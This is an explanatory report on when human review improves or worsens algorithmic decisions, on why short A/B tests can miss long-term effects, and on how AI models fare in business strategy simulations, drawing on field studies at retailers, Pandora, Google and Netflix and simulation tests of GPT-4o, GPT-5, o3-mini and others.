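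The researchers had some shops follow the buyers' overrides while other, randomly selected shops followed the software. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market and still growing. The overall result was negative because most car parts are in the mature or declining stage, where the software did better.

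The software forecast demand from sources such as car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history, but a new part has no sales history. Buyers told the researchers that they often talked to the manufacturers' staff, who see early which parts are wearing out. This is because the owner of a car under warranty gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. A buyer could therefore hear over a drink that a new brake part was in demand, long before the retailer had sold any.

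This is unusually good evidence, because a year is long for such a trial and the shops were real. But the retailer sold and replaced its stock only about once a year, so the trial covered roughly one cycle. It also tested only the buyers' vetoes. The software may have failed to flag some products that deserved removal, and a buyer who only reviews its recommendations would not have corrected that.

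### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hiring managers also have private information, because they meet the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red according to how well their answers matched those of successful workers. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they wanted.

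The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. They followed some locations for more than two years. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

They then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired workers who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

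This was not a randomised experiment, and the managers may not have chosen badly. The green applicants may have turned the job down or been unusually weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired later. The managers' exceptions turned out worst when they went most strongly against the test. Greens passed over for a red applicant later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did. For greens passed over for a yellow applicant, the difference was only 4% and could be chance.

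Length of employment is a proxy measure, and a manager might accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour where the companies recorded it. They warn against applying the result to more complex jobs, where a manager's impressions may be more valuable. The managers they studied also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

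As in the laboratory, the managers did better with the machine's advice than without it, but they would probably have done even better if they had overruled it less.

### Prices for metal and clothes

A seller of aluminium and steel had a machine comment on its salespeople's pricing decisions, instead of having people review the machine's. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a separate model of each salesperson from that person's past prices. Each model estimated what the salesperson would normally charge for a given order, not the most profitable price.

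Salespeople first entered their own price. For a random 58% of quotes, they then saw their model's price and could revise their own. Over eight working days and 2,075 quotes, average profit per item rose about 11%, from $94.16 to $105.11, mainly because more customers accepted the quote. The salespeople moved towards the recommended price in only about a fifth of cases. Many told Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer that the tool might help their colleagues but that their own customers were "different".

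People can benefit from an automated copy of themselves because the copy is more consistent. Its recommendations are not affected by a good morning or a memorable phone call. For instance, the salespeople tended to lower their prices after a day when many customers had accepted, and the recommendations offset most of that effect.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also simulated pricing without people, and the models' prices alone earned 4.9% more than the salespeople's. A mixed system, in which software decided whether the model or the salesperson should price each quote, earned 7.8% more. It gave people the more complex quotes, such as those with many items or special processing. Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) adds that orders from new customers also benefit from having a person involved. The simulated gains are not comparable with the 11%, which came from real sales,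 and nobody has tested the mixed system on customers. The eight-day experiment was also too short to show whether regular customers who received lower prices began to expect them.

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested how to tell good overrides from bad ones. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in one part of the range can replace it with a bigger discount. The managers may have spotted a change in fashion before it shows up in the data, but they choose one discount for all countries, even though demand differs from country to country.

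Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these overrides by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at its own price and at the manager's. For 15 days, they blocked a random selection of overrides from the worse half of the ranking, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Prices on the affected products rose by about 30%, sales fell by 65% and profit rose by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because these products had been earning very little, and some were making a loss.

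In another trial, which lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products, Huelden and colleagues blocked overrides regardless of their quality. Revenue from the products that managers had wanted to discount fell by 38%. Profit did not change significantly overall, but blocking the better half of the overrides reduced it. Zalando would therefore do best to accept only some overrides. Huelden and colleagues suggest that good overrides work because they let well-informed managers exceed the software's safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week.

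The filter has a weakness, since it uses the software's forecast to evaluate the people who are supposed to correct it. If conditions change, the forecast may be wrong for the same reason the manager wants to intervene, and the filter would then block the overrides the company most needs. Two weeks is also a short horizon for fashion. A discount that looks wasteful in March may clear coats that the shop would otherwise sell for even less in May.

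### When review pays

A short formula connects these results. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong. Reviewers correct a share *h* of those errors, but they also spoil a share *f* of the machine's right decisions. After review, the error rate is

*e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

This is lower than *e* if the reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil, that is, if *e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*. Rearranged, review helps when

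*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / *h*.

Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors and spoil 4% of the right decisions. Then *f* / *h* is 0.08, and review helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 7.4% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, review raises the error rate to 6.3%. Of every 1,000 decisions, the reviewers correct 25 and spoil 38, because there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewers reduce the error rate to 13.2%.

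The formula also explains how the bird-watchers could be more accurate with the machine's help than either they or the machine were alone. A reviewer who ignores the machine and is right 81% of the time corrects 81% of its errors and overturns 19% of its right decisions, so the combined accuracy is just 81%. To reach 90%, the reviewers had to override the machine selectively, agreeing with it more often when it was right.

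In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI rejected 26% of its recommendations and ended up 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI. These figures roughly imply that they corrected about 52% of its errors and wrongly rejected about 22% of its right answers. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 29% of the time, and it was wrong 15% of the time. This estimate is crude, since the same calculation for the weaker AI suggests that recruiters who were right only 72% of the time without help corrected about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe.

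### How a shift in conditions can reverse the verdict

A test of human review may not hold when conditions change. In a calm year, a company may find that review raises the error rate from 5% to 6.3%, and sensibly abolish it. If the market then changes and the machine's error rate rises to 20%, the company no longer has the review that would have prevented about a third of the errors.

Keeping the reviewers does not fully solve this, because years of approving good decisions may have made them inattentive. The table uses invented rates to compare the attentive reviewers with two kinds of inattentive ones: those who have almost entirely stopped overriding decisions, and those who no longer look for real errors but still change prices out of habit.

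| Machine's error rate | Attentive (*h* = 50%, *f* = 4%) | Rarely override (*h* = 10%, *f* = 0.8%) | Override out of habit (*h* = 10%, *f* = 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 18.6% | 21.2% |

Reviewers who rarely override the machine do little damage in the calm period, so they look better than the attentive ones, but they are of little use after the shift. This makes automation bias dangerous in practice, because a company that judges its reviewers by their results in calm periods will favour those who approve everything.

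A sudden change in the market can also affect the reviewers' judgement. They will catch more of the machine's mistakes if they have heard about the change, and perhaps fewer if they have only worked in calm years. None of the field studies was designed to test the effect of such a change, so they do not show which is more common. New car parts are the nearest equivalent, because the software also had no relevant past data for them. The buyers did better there because they had another source of information.

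### When some errors cost more than others

Some errors often cost far more than others, but the formula treats them all as equal, whether the machine or the reviewer makes them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another case in which thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost any reviewer would notice a price of a penny, and a reviewer's own bad override might only mean charging £12 instead of £11.

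If each machine error that review could correct costs *k* times as much as a decision that a reviewer spoils, the condition becomes

*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / (*h* × *k*).

With *k* = 10 and the attentive reviewers, the threshold falls from 7.4% to about 0.8%. Review would then be worthwhile at an error rate of 5%, even though it increases the number of errors. Review can also reduce the number of errors and still not be worthwhile. If a reviewer wrongly rejects the software's proposal to replace a dangerous part, that mistake may cost far more than the unnecessary replacements that review prevents.

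The formula also leaves out reviewers' pay and the cost of delay, both of which make review less worthwhile. And it treats decisions as either right or wrong, but a price can be slightly wrong. For prices, it is better to compare profit directly, as in the field experiments.

### Reviewing only some decisions

A company can use the formula to estimate what it would gain by reviewing only its riskier decisions, as Dayos does with its IT requests. Suppose 90% of a shop's stock decisions concern established products, for which the software is wrong 5% of the time, and 10% concern new ones, for which it is wrong 40% of the time. Without review, the overall error rate is 8.5%. It falls to about 7.9% if the attentive reviewers check every decision, and to about 6.7% if they check only those on new products, which is a tenth of the work. The gain would probably be larger in practice, because reviewers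 with fewer decisions to check could spend longer on each.

A company can easily observe a product's age and the number of items in an order in advance, but not a change in customers' tastes. A system that sends only unusual-looking cases to a person may therefore miss an ordinary-looking order that has become a mistake. If the company also audits a sample of routine decisions, as Dayos does, a rise in the errors found gives it a reason to widen the review before the losses show up in its annual results.

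A company can estimate *h* by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Estimating *f* is harder, because a company rarely sees what would have happened without an override. To find out, the car parts retailer and Zalando ignored a random selection of overrides and compared the results.

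## Long-running experiments on short-term and long-term results

Zalando's two-week trials were a normal length. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of customers different versions of something, such as a price or a web page, and compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects knowledge about these tests from 26 experts at online platforms and universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and large platforms run at least 10,000 a year.

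A company may stop collecting results from a test while customers are still reacting to the decision. If customers take a year to change their habits, a two-week test measures only the start of their reaction. Adding more customers to the test makes the estimate for those two weeks more precise, but it does not measure later effects.

### Pandora's adverts

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts its music with adverts. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora played different numbers of adverts to different listeners. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break. Another 10% of listeners kept the usual schedule of four breaks with 1.5 adverts. Almost 35 million people took part, and they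 stayed in the same group for all 21 months.

The groups differed less than planned, because Pandora did not always have a suitable advert to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps. Listeners heard about 2.7 adverts an hour in the lowest group, 3.6 on the usual schedule and 5.0 in the highest group.

At first, 1% more adverts reduced listening time by about 0.02%. The effect grew, levelled off after 12 to 15 months and ended at about 0.07%. By the last month, the group with the most adverts was listening about 2.9% less than people on the usual schedule, and the group with the fewest was listening 1.8% more. Most of the lost time came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they did use it. Goli and colleagues think that listeners gradually noticed the change and adjusted their habits.

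Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found a similar delay in a later 18-month experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. Once again, listening took over a year to settle, but subscriptions to the ad-free version settled in less than six months. How long a test needs to run therefore depends on which result the company cares about.

### What a short test would have chosen

Suppose Pandora had let software add adverts as long as listening fell by no more than 0.5%. The limit is invented, but the table uses the reported effects and the usual 3.6 adverts an hour.

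| Estimated loss of listening per 1% more adverts | Increase the software would choose | Adverts per hour | Eventual loss of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (early estimate) | 25% | 4.5 | 1.75% |
| 0.07% (final estimate) | 7% | 3.9 | 0.5% |

If it relied on the early estimate, the software would add more than three times as many adverts as it should, and listening would eventually fall by three and a half times the limit. A two-week test would have done no better, since the early estimate already covers about a month.

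The group with the most adverts heard about 38% more an hour and listened only 2.9% less, so it still heard roughly a third more adverts in total. The drop in listening therefore does not mean that Pandora would have earned more with fewer adverts. Software told to play as many adverts as possible would have chosen the highest setting even after 21 months. Each extra advert an hour also raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by about 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share who had listened at all in the last month by about 0.34 points. Under their agreement with Pandora, Goli and colleagues could not publish a full comparison of costs and benefits.

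### How Google isolated learned behaviour

Google's problem was that people can learn to ignore adverts. If a search page shows more of them, clicks may rise at once because there is more to click on, then fall as users stop looking. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary test for longer is not enough, because the immediate effect of the extra adverts varies with the season and with other changes to the page. These variations can be larger than the effect of users learning to ignore them.

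To separate the immediate effect of extra adverts from what users learned over time, Google's researchers showed one group more adverts for several months, then gave it and the control group identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned. This method gives no results until the end, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day they drew a fresh sample of users from the control group and showed them the extra adverts for that day only. These users saw the same page as the long-term group but had not had months to get used to it, so comparing the two groups showed the learning as it happened.

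In ten such tests, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, along a roughly exponential curve. The change depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures.

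An exponential curve makes it possible to estimate how much a short test misses. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media platforms change how they rank content, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows such a curve, the share of the final effect visible after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/30).

The effect reaches about 28% of its final size by day 14 and 88% after three months. A test that averages its results over the first two weeks would measure only about 15% of the final effect.

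### How often short tests mislead

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used Google's method and got a less worrying result. They varied the spacing of adverts on LinkedIn for about three months. Showing more adverts raised revenue at first and later, and the learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. However, most of the learned effects were still changing when they reported, and the Pandora experiment would also have looked less worrying after three months.

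Short tests usually show at least the direction of the long-term effect correctly. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly agreed that an effect is rarely positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse. Researchers at Microsoft said in 2012 that they could not find any test in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. The evidence is incomplete because companies usually stop tests with very bad early results and seldom publish long tests.

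The known exceptions include some settings that companies might well hand over to software:

- Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- Facebook also sent some users only the more relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.
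- Video games can raise revenue by charging players aggressively, then lose it as players leave.
- Airbnb found that short price tests can give the wrong sign. It typically tests pricing algorithms for four months.

Misjudging the size of an effect can matter too. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A company that based its spending on the first figure would have paid too much for the change.

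### Predicting the long-term result

A company that makes thousands of decisions cannot test each one for a year. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a remedy called the surrogate index, which predicts the long-term result from several early measures. A music service could use it as follows:

1. Take the records of past listeners and fit a model that predicts their listening over a year from their first month, for example from the number of days they listened and songs they skipped.
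2. Run a one-month test and use the model to predict each participant's listening over the year.
3. Compare the average predictions for the two groups.

In an invented example, each extra day of use in the first month predicts 10 more hours of use over the year. If a new advert schedule reduces first-month use by 0.2 days per listener, the index predicts a loss of 2 hours. Software can then choose the schedule with the best predicted results for the year instead of the best results for the first month.

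The key assumption is surrogacy. Let *Y* be the long-term result, *S* the early measures, *X* what the company knew about the customer before the test, and *T* the group the customer was in. In the form used by Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, the assumption is

E[*Y* | *T*, *S*, *X*] = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

where E means the average. In other words, once the company knows the early measures, knowing the customer's group should not improve the prediction.

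A test like Pandora's could easily violate this. Two similar listeners might both use the service on 20 days in the first month, so the index would predict the same outcome for the year for both. But if one will hear more adverts for the next 20 months, that listener is more likely to leave. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service raises this problem, because it continues to affect customers after the test.

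Past data can also mislead when something else affects both the early measures and the long-term result. For example, people with a lot of free time listen more both this month and next year, but a trick that gets them to listen more this month doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an index may then overstate long-term effects, and that customers may even become more active at first but later be more likely to leave.

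Pandora's records show how large such errors can be. In the experiment, one more advert an hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Goli and colleagues also used three standard methods to estimate the effect from ordinary differences among the 18 million listeners on the usual schedule, and got losses of 3.5%, 6.3% and 11.5%. One likely reason for the overestimates is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert. Heavy listeners use up the available adverts and then hear fewer per hour, so it looks as if fewer adverts made them listen more.

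### How a shift in conditions breaks the index

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists a separate assumption, comparability, which requires the early measures to predict the long-term result in the same way in the old data and the new test. A change in conditions can violate this assumption even if surrogacy holds.

Suppose a rival launches a free music service. If every listener then uses the company's service for the same number of hours less, the predictions for both groups are too high by the same amount, and the predicted difference between the groups is still correct. But if people who skip a day now tend to try the rival, each lost day of use might reduce listening over the year by 30 hours instead of 10. The new advert schedule would then reduce listening by 6 hours per listener, while the index would still predict a loss of 2.

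Retraining the model would not solve this quickly. A model that predicts a full year can learn only from customers whose first month was at least a year ago, so the company would have to wait a year for complete records of how people behave with the rival in the market. Longer-term predictions therefore rely on older data, which makes them more vulnerable to change.

### Tests on company data

Netflix ran one of the largest published tests of a surrogate index. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), researchers compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days, using 1,098 versions from 200 A/B tests. The two led to the same conclusion in 95% of cases, but of the changes that qualified for launch on the 14-day predictions, only 79% also qualified on the 63-day results. Overall agreement is probably higher because many versions made little difference, and those are easy to rule out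 on either measure.

Results from the food delivery company DoorDash were less favourable. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 of the company's experiments to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. If surrogacy and comparability both held, and the relationships were linear, the effect of a change should develop over time in the same way as customers' ordinary behaviour. It did not, and chance alone would produce such a large discrepancy only about twice in 100,000 tries.

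Hartog and colleagues instead predict a late effect from the early effects in similar past experiments, which does not require surrogacy. On DoorDash's data, this worked better than simplified versions of the surrogate index. But the method needs a large collection of past experiments, and a new kind of change may have no close match among them. Both the Netflix and DoorDash tests also end after about two months, and at Pandora, most of the effect came later than that.

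A company may not notice that its index is wrong. Chen tested one on an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the purchases and predicting them from earlier signals. The estimated effect was off by about 25% on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A statistical check for this problem detected it in 11% of trials. The check also detected a similar problem in an experiment with 14 million users, but few companies have that many customers.

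Chen recommends correcting the predictions with the results of customers who joined the test early enough for their outcomes to be known. This works if these early customers are typical of everyone in the test, but fails if the effect of the change drifts while customers are still joining.

Optimising the prediction can also raise it while the long-term result stays the same. One expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop imagined a company that had found a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. The company could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay. Nobody needs to misreport anything for this to happen, and software that tries thousands of options is likely to find such tricks.

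### Giving the machine a longer target

A longer-term target can improve automated decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule optimised for revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. A rule optimised for a surrogate index, which uses early results to predict 18-month revenue, did better. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the company eventually received.

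In 2011, Google also changed the formula that ranks adverts to include the lasting effect of showing each one, according to Hohnhold and colleagues. Software still ranked the adverts, but people had redefined what counted as a good result.

In cases like these, the problem may be the target rather than the automation. A manager who had only Pandora's early figures and the 0.5% limit would also have chosen 4.5 adverts an hour. But a longer-term target does not correct a bad estimate of risk like the one in the earlier investment example, and an index trained on data from calm years may contain the same error. An index is also of little use for one-off decisions such as the battery factory.

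For frequent decisions, the target can be simple. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found it hard to improve on the early value of the measure the company cares about, and they distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain. They also agreed that a company cannot check any index without running at least a few long experiments. Such an experiment can leave out most customers. In Pandora's, each tested schedule affected only 1% of listeners.

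## AI models in strategy simulations that trade current profit for later growth

A company can test a notification on 1% of its customers, but it can't test a decision to build a battery factory that way. Researchers have therefore given AI models simulated companies to run. A simulation fits years of decisions into an hour or two and puts many players in the same market, so researchers can see whether a model will give up some profit now for growth later.

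### A car company and a sudden shock

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, which ran from February to July 2024. In it, 344 people and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, played the same game, which used real data on car prices, sales and economic events such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The human players were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank.

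Each player acted as chief executive of a car company and chose from more than 500,000 combinations of decisions each financial year. The aim was to make the company as valuable as possible and to avoid dismissal by a virtual board, which set performance targets.

According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the researchers Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and Zahra compared GPT-4o with only the best two students and the best two managers. GPT-4o did better on most measures, including profitability, product design, stock control and pricing. In Entrepreneur's *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*, Mudassir explains that players could design 250,000 different cars. People let their own tastes, such as a preferred body shape, influence their designs, while GPT-4o looked for whatever customers would value most.

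The game also included shocks modelled on the pandemic. TechSpot mentions unpredictable demand, collapsing prices and strained supply chains. After its early success, GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. The best students had grown more cautiously and could adapt. The bank's managers had played much like GPT-4o. The board dismissed them later than the model, according to TechSpot, but sooner than the students.

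Other accounts make the managers' result harder to interpret. McConnell (2025), in *Hamza Mudassir on AI outperforming CEOs and creating exec digital twins*, notes that executives often stopped playing to protect their reputations, so their short games may not reflect bad strategy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI*, human executives built in flexibility, which is hard to reconcile with their early dismissal.

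Neither the school nor these press reports say how many games GPT-4o played, what instructions it was given, how many years anyone lasted or how large GPT-4o's lead was. If GPT-4o played only once or twice, its early dismissal could have been bad luck. The four people in the comparison were also the best of 344, so some of them may have been lucky.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's results cover only the years before its dismissal, which would leave out most of the bad period. Suppose an aggressive company earns 12 a year for three years before the board dismisses its chief executive. A cautious one earns 10 a year for three years, 2 in the year of the shock and 10 in each of the next four. The aggressive company has the higher yearly average (12 against 9) but half the total (36 against 72).

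Mudassir, whose firm designed the game, told the interviewer that GPT-4o lacked information on how to react to an event like Covid. This explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-4o's training data covered the pandemic at length, and a company that has committed everything to growth has few good options in a crisis, even if its chief executive is well informed.

### A battery company with an ageing product

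Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a larger and much better documented test in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*. They used Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach students to balance exploitation and exploration. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, 80% of revenue comes from an established type of lead-acid battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology that suits few customers so far.

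Every year, the player sets a price and a sales forecast for each product and divides a research budget among features such as energy density and recharge time. Around year 4, foreign competition pushes down prices, and sales of the older battery fall. Cheaper production and careful price cuts soften the fall but can't prevent it. Supercapacitor sales can grow very quickly, but only after several years of research on the features customers find most lacking, because a single year's spending achieves almost nothing.

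Players who ignore supercapacitors can earn high profits and still end with a weaker company than they started with, while those who commit to them too early lose the profits that pay for the research. Players usually do best by cutting costs in the old business while spending modestly on a few supercapacitor features from early on.

The company dismisses the player, which ends the simulation, if:

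- sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year,
- sales stay more than 20% short for more than three years, or
- the division makes a net loss three years in a row.

Forecasts also limit research spending, which cannot exceed 3% of predicted revenue. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the company will actually sell $200 million of batteries. An accurate forecast allows $6 million for research. A forecast of $300 million allows $9 million, but sales then fall 33% short, which the company will tolerate for only three years. A forecast of $400 million allows $12 million and leads to immediate dismissal.

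Students who play the simulation decide for themselves whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. To rank the AI models, Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, which they left out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice. On each measure, the worst run scored 0, the best scored 1 and the others fell proportionally in between. The overall score was the plain average:

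score = (profit + revenue + final-year supercapacitor revenue) / 3.

The final-year figure is a proxy measure for the company's prospects after year 8.

### Preventing memorised answers

Teaching materials for Back Bay Battery are public, so a model could win by reproducing a strategy from its training data. To reduce this risk, Allen and McDonald rewrote the introduction and replaced every distinctive name. The company became "EnergyCo" and supercapacitors became "Quantum Storage Cells".

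They checked this by asking six models about the simulation. Four could explain in detail how to win when the question used the real name, but none gave relevant advice when it used "EnergyCo". The new name alone therefore does not prompt the old advice, but a model playing the simulation receives much more than a name, and might still recognise an eight-year game about a battery maker with one old and one new product.

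Memorisation is unlikely to explain the main result, though. Newer models were probably trained on at least as much text about the simulation as older ones, so memorisation should have raised their scores, but many of them did worse.

### The more profitable models scored lower

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading US university.

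GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. Scores then rose, and several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were better at most other tasks, scored below the students. They earned high profits but very little from supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 stopped supercapacitor research, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald added in December 2025, also fell below the student average. Open-source models generally did worse than proprietary ones.

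Up to o4-mini, models that did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, also tended to run the battery company better. Among the most advanced models, the relationship reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that training models to excel at coding, chat and science may have made them worse at handling uncertainty, but they did not test this by comparing training methods.

Release dates don't fully explain the pattern either. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the students. Several of the best performers were smaller or cheaper versions of their makers' models. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test in which 11 models managed a simulated company's finances. The best was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, though it scored only about half as much as human experts.

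### Profit may have been a reasonable goal

The standard instructions to each model were to make decisions "for the upcoming year", with no stated goal. A manager with the same instructions might well aim for profit, since most companies want it and the simulation reports it every year.

As in the earlier investment example, the decision depends on how far ahead the model looks. Back Bay Battery lasts eight years, and a model that counted only profits within that period might correctly decide that supercapacitors were not worth the money. It would then score badly because part of the score rewards prospects after the game ends.

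Profit also makes up only a third of the score. In the AI runs, total revenue and final-year supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together), so the score nearly counts growth twice. The correlation between profit and supercapacitor revenue was only 0.20.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter:

| | Profit | Revenue | Final-year supercapacitor revenue | Equal weights | 60% profit, 20% each for the others |
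|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Balanced model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The balanced model scores higher under equal weights, but the profit-seeking one scores higher once profit counts for more than about 56% of the score. A company that has to repay a large loan next year could reasonably give profit that much weight. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score depends on its weights and advise readers to look at the separate results too.

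The scaling is another weakness. Supercapacitor sales can grow exponentially, so one exceptional run can set the top of the scale so high that moderately successful runs score close to zero. If the best run ended with $500 million of supercapacitor revenue and the worst with none, a run with $50 million would score only 0.1 on that measure.

### Changing the instructions and the rules

Allen and McDonald ran two further tests that help separate these explanations. In one, they told the models to maximise supercapacitor revenue while keeping the existing business profitable. In the other, they used an easier version of the simulation without dismissals.

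| Version | GPT-5 and o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | High profit, little supercapacitor revenue | First place |
| Instructions stress the new technology | Slightly better scores | Much worse, with earlier dismissals |
| No dismissals | Still high profit and little supercapacitor revenue | Noticeably worse |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 only a little, and it still did worse than the lighter models had done under the standard instructions. This suggests that any misunderstanding of the goal was only part of the problem, and that GPT-5 also had trouble working out when and how to invest.

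However, the revised instructions mistakenly asked for the highest supercapacitor revenue "by the end of year 10", although the simulation ends after year 8. A model that planned for ten years could have postponed spending or accepted lower sales in year 8. The instructions also named only one of the three results in the score. A fairer test would state all three, their weights and the correct final year.

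o3-mini showed the opposite risk. When its goal was the new technology, it overspent on supercapacitors, lost the profits of the old business and was soon fired. A company that delegates such a choice can therefore make a cautious model reckless by changing one sentence in its instructions. Whoever writes those instructions makes part of the strategic decision, even if the model chooses every number.

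Allen and McDonald found that o3-mini came first largely by setting cautious prices, which made dismissal less likely. In many runs it spent very little on supercapacitors and still ended with about $50 million of revenue from them. Its high score was therefore better evidence that it could avoid dismissal than that it planned ahead. In the version without dismissals, models of a similar age that invested more tended to beat it.

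GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did much better without dismissals and ranked first, which suggests that at least one of the most advanced models of 2025 could manage the trade-off. Most of the others, including GPT-5 and o3, still tended to favour profit, so the dismissal rules can't fully explain this tendency.

In the standard version, early dismissals also contributed to the low revenue of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these models earned high profits, they seem more likely to have been dismissed for missing forecasts than for three years of losses. A model could miss its forecasts by assuming that sales would continue as they had before the year-4 downturn. That would be a failure to adjust to changed conditions rather than a choice of too short a horizon.

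### Limits of the comparison with students

Like the models, the students were not told which result to maximise. But their course covered exploration, exploitation and disruption, so they had good reason to suspect that the new technology mattered. The models got no such hint from the standard instructions.

The students also played at home, usually for one or two hours and without a grade at stake. From 2023 onwards, Allen and McDonald told students not to use AI but could not check whether they did. Average profits did not change significantly between years, so AI use probably did not distort the average much. But these were students' first attempts, and experienced managers in a real battery company would have engineers and customers to consult and far more time to do so.

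The AI models' job was artificially simple in other ways too. A program collected all the relevant information, prompted them for 14 numbers a year and rejected any answer that went over budget. *CEO-Bench* (2026) and other newer tests give AI agents a more active role in running a company.

### One market with a built-in lesson

Allen and McDonald ran the simulation hundreds of times, but every player faced the same market. The simulation contains no randomness, so the same decisions always produce the same results. More runs show more clearly how a model behaves in this market, but they don't show how it would do if the downturn came in year 2 or never came.

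The designers of Back Bay Battery wanted to teach students about disruptive technology, so supercapacitors succeed if the player funds the right features for long enough. Outside the simulation, new technologies often fail. A model that favours new technology regardless of the evidence could do well in Back Bay Battery but ruin a company in a market where the established product remained dominant. To distinguish foresight from this preference, researchers would need some versions of the simulation in which investing in the new technology is a mistake.

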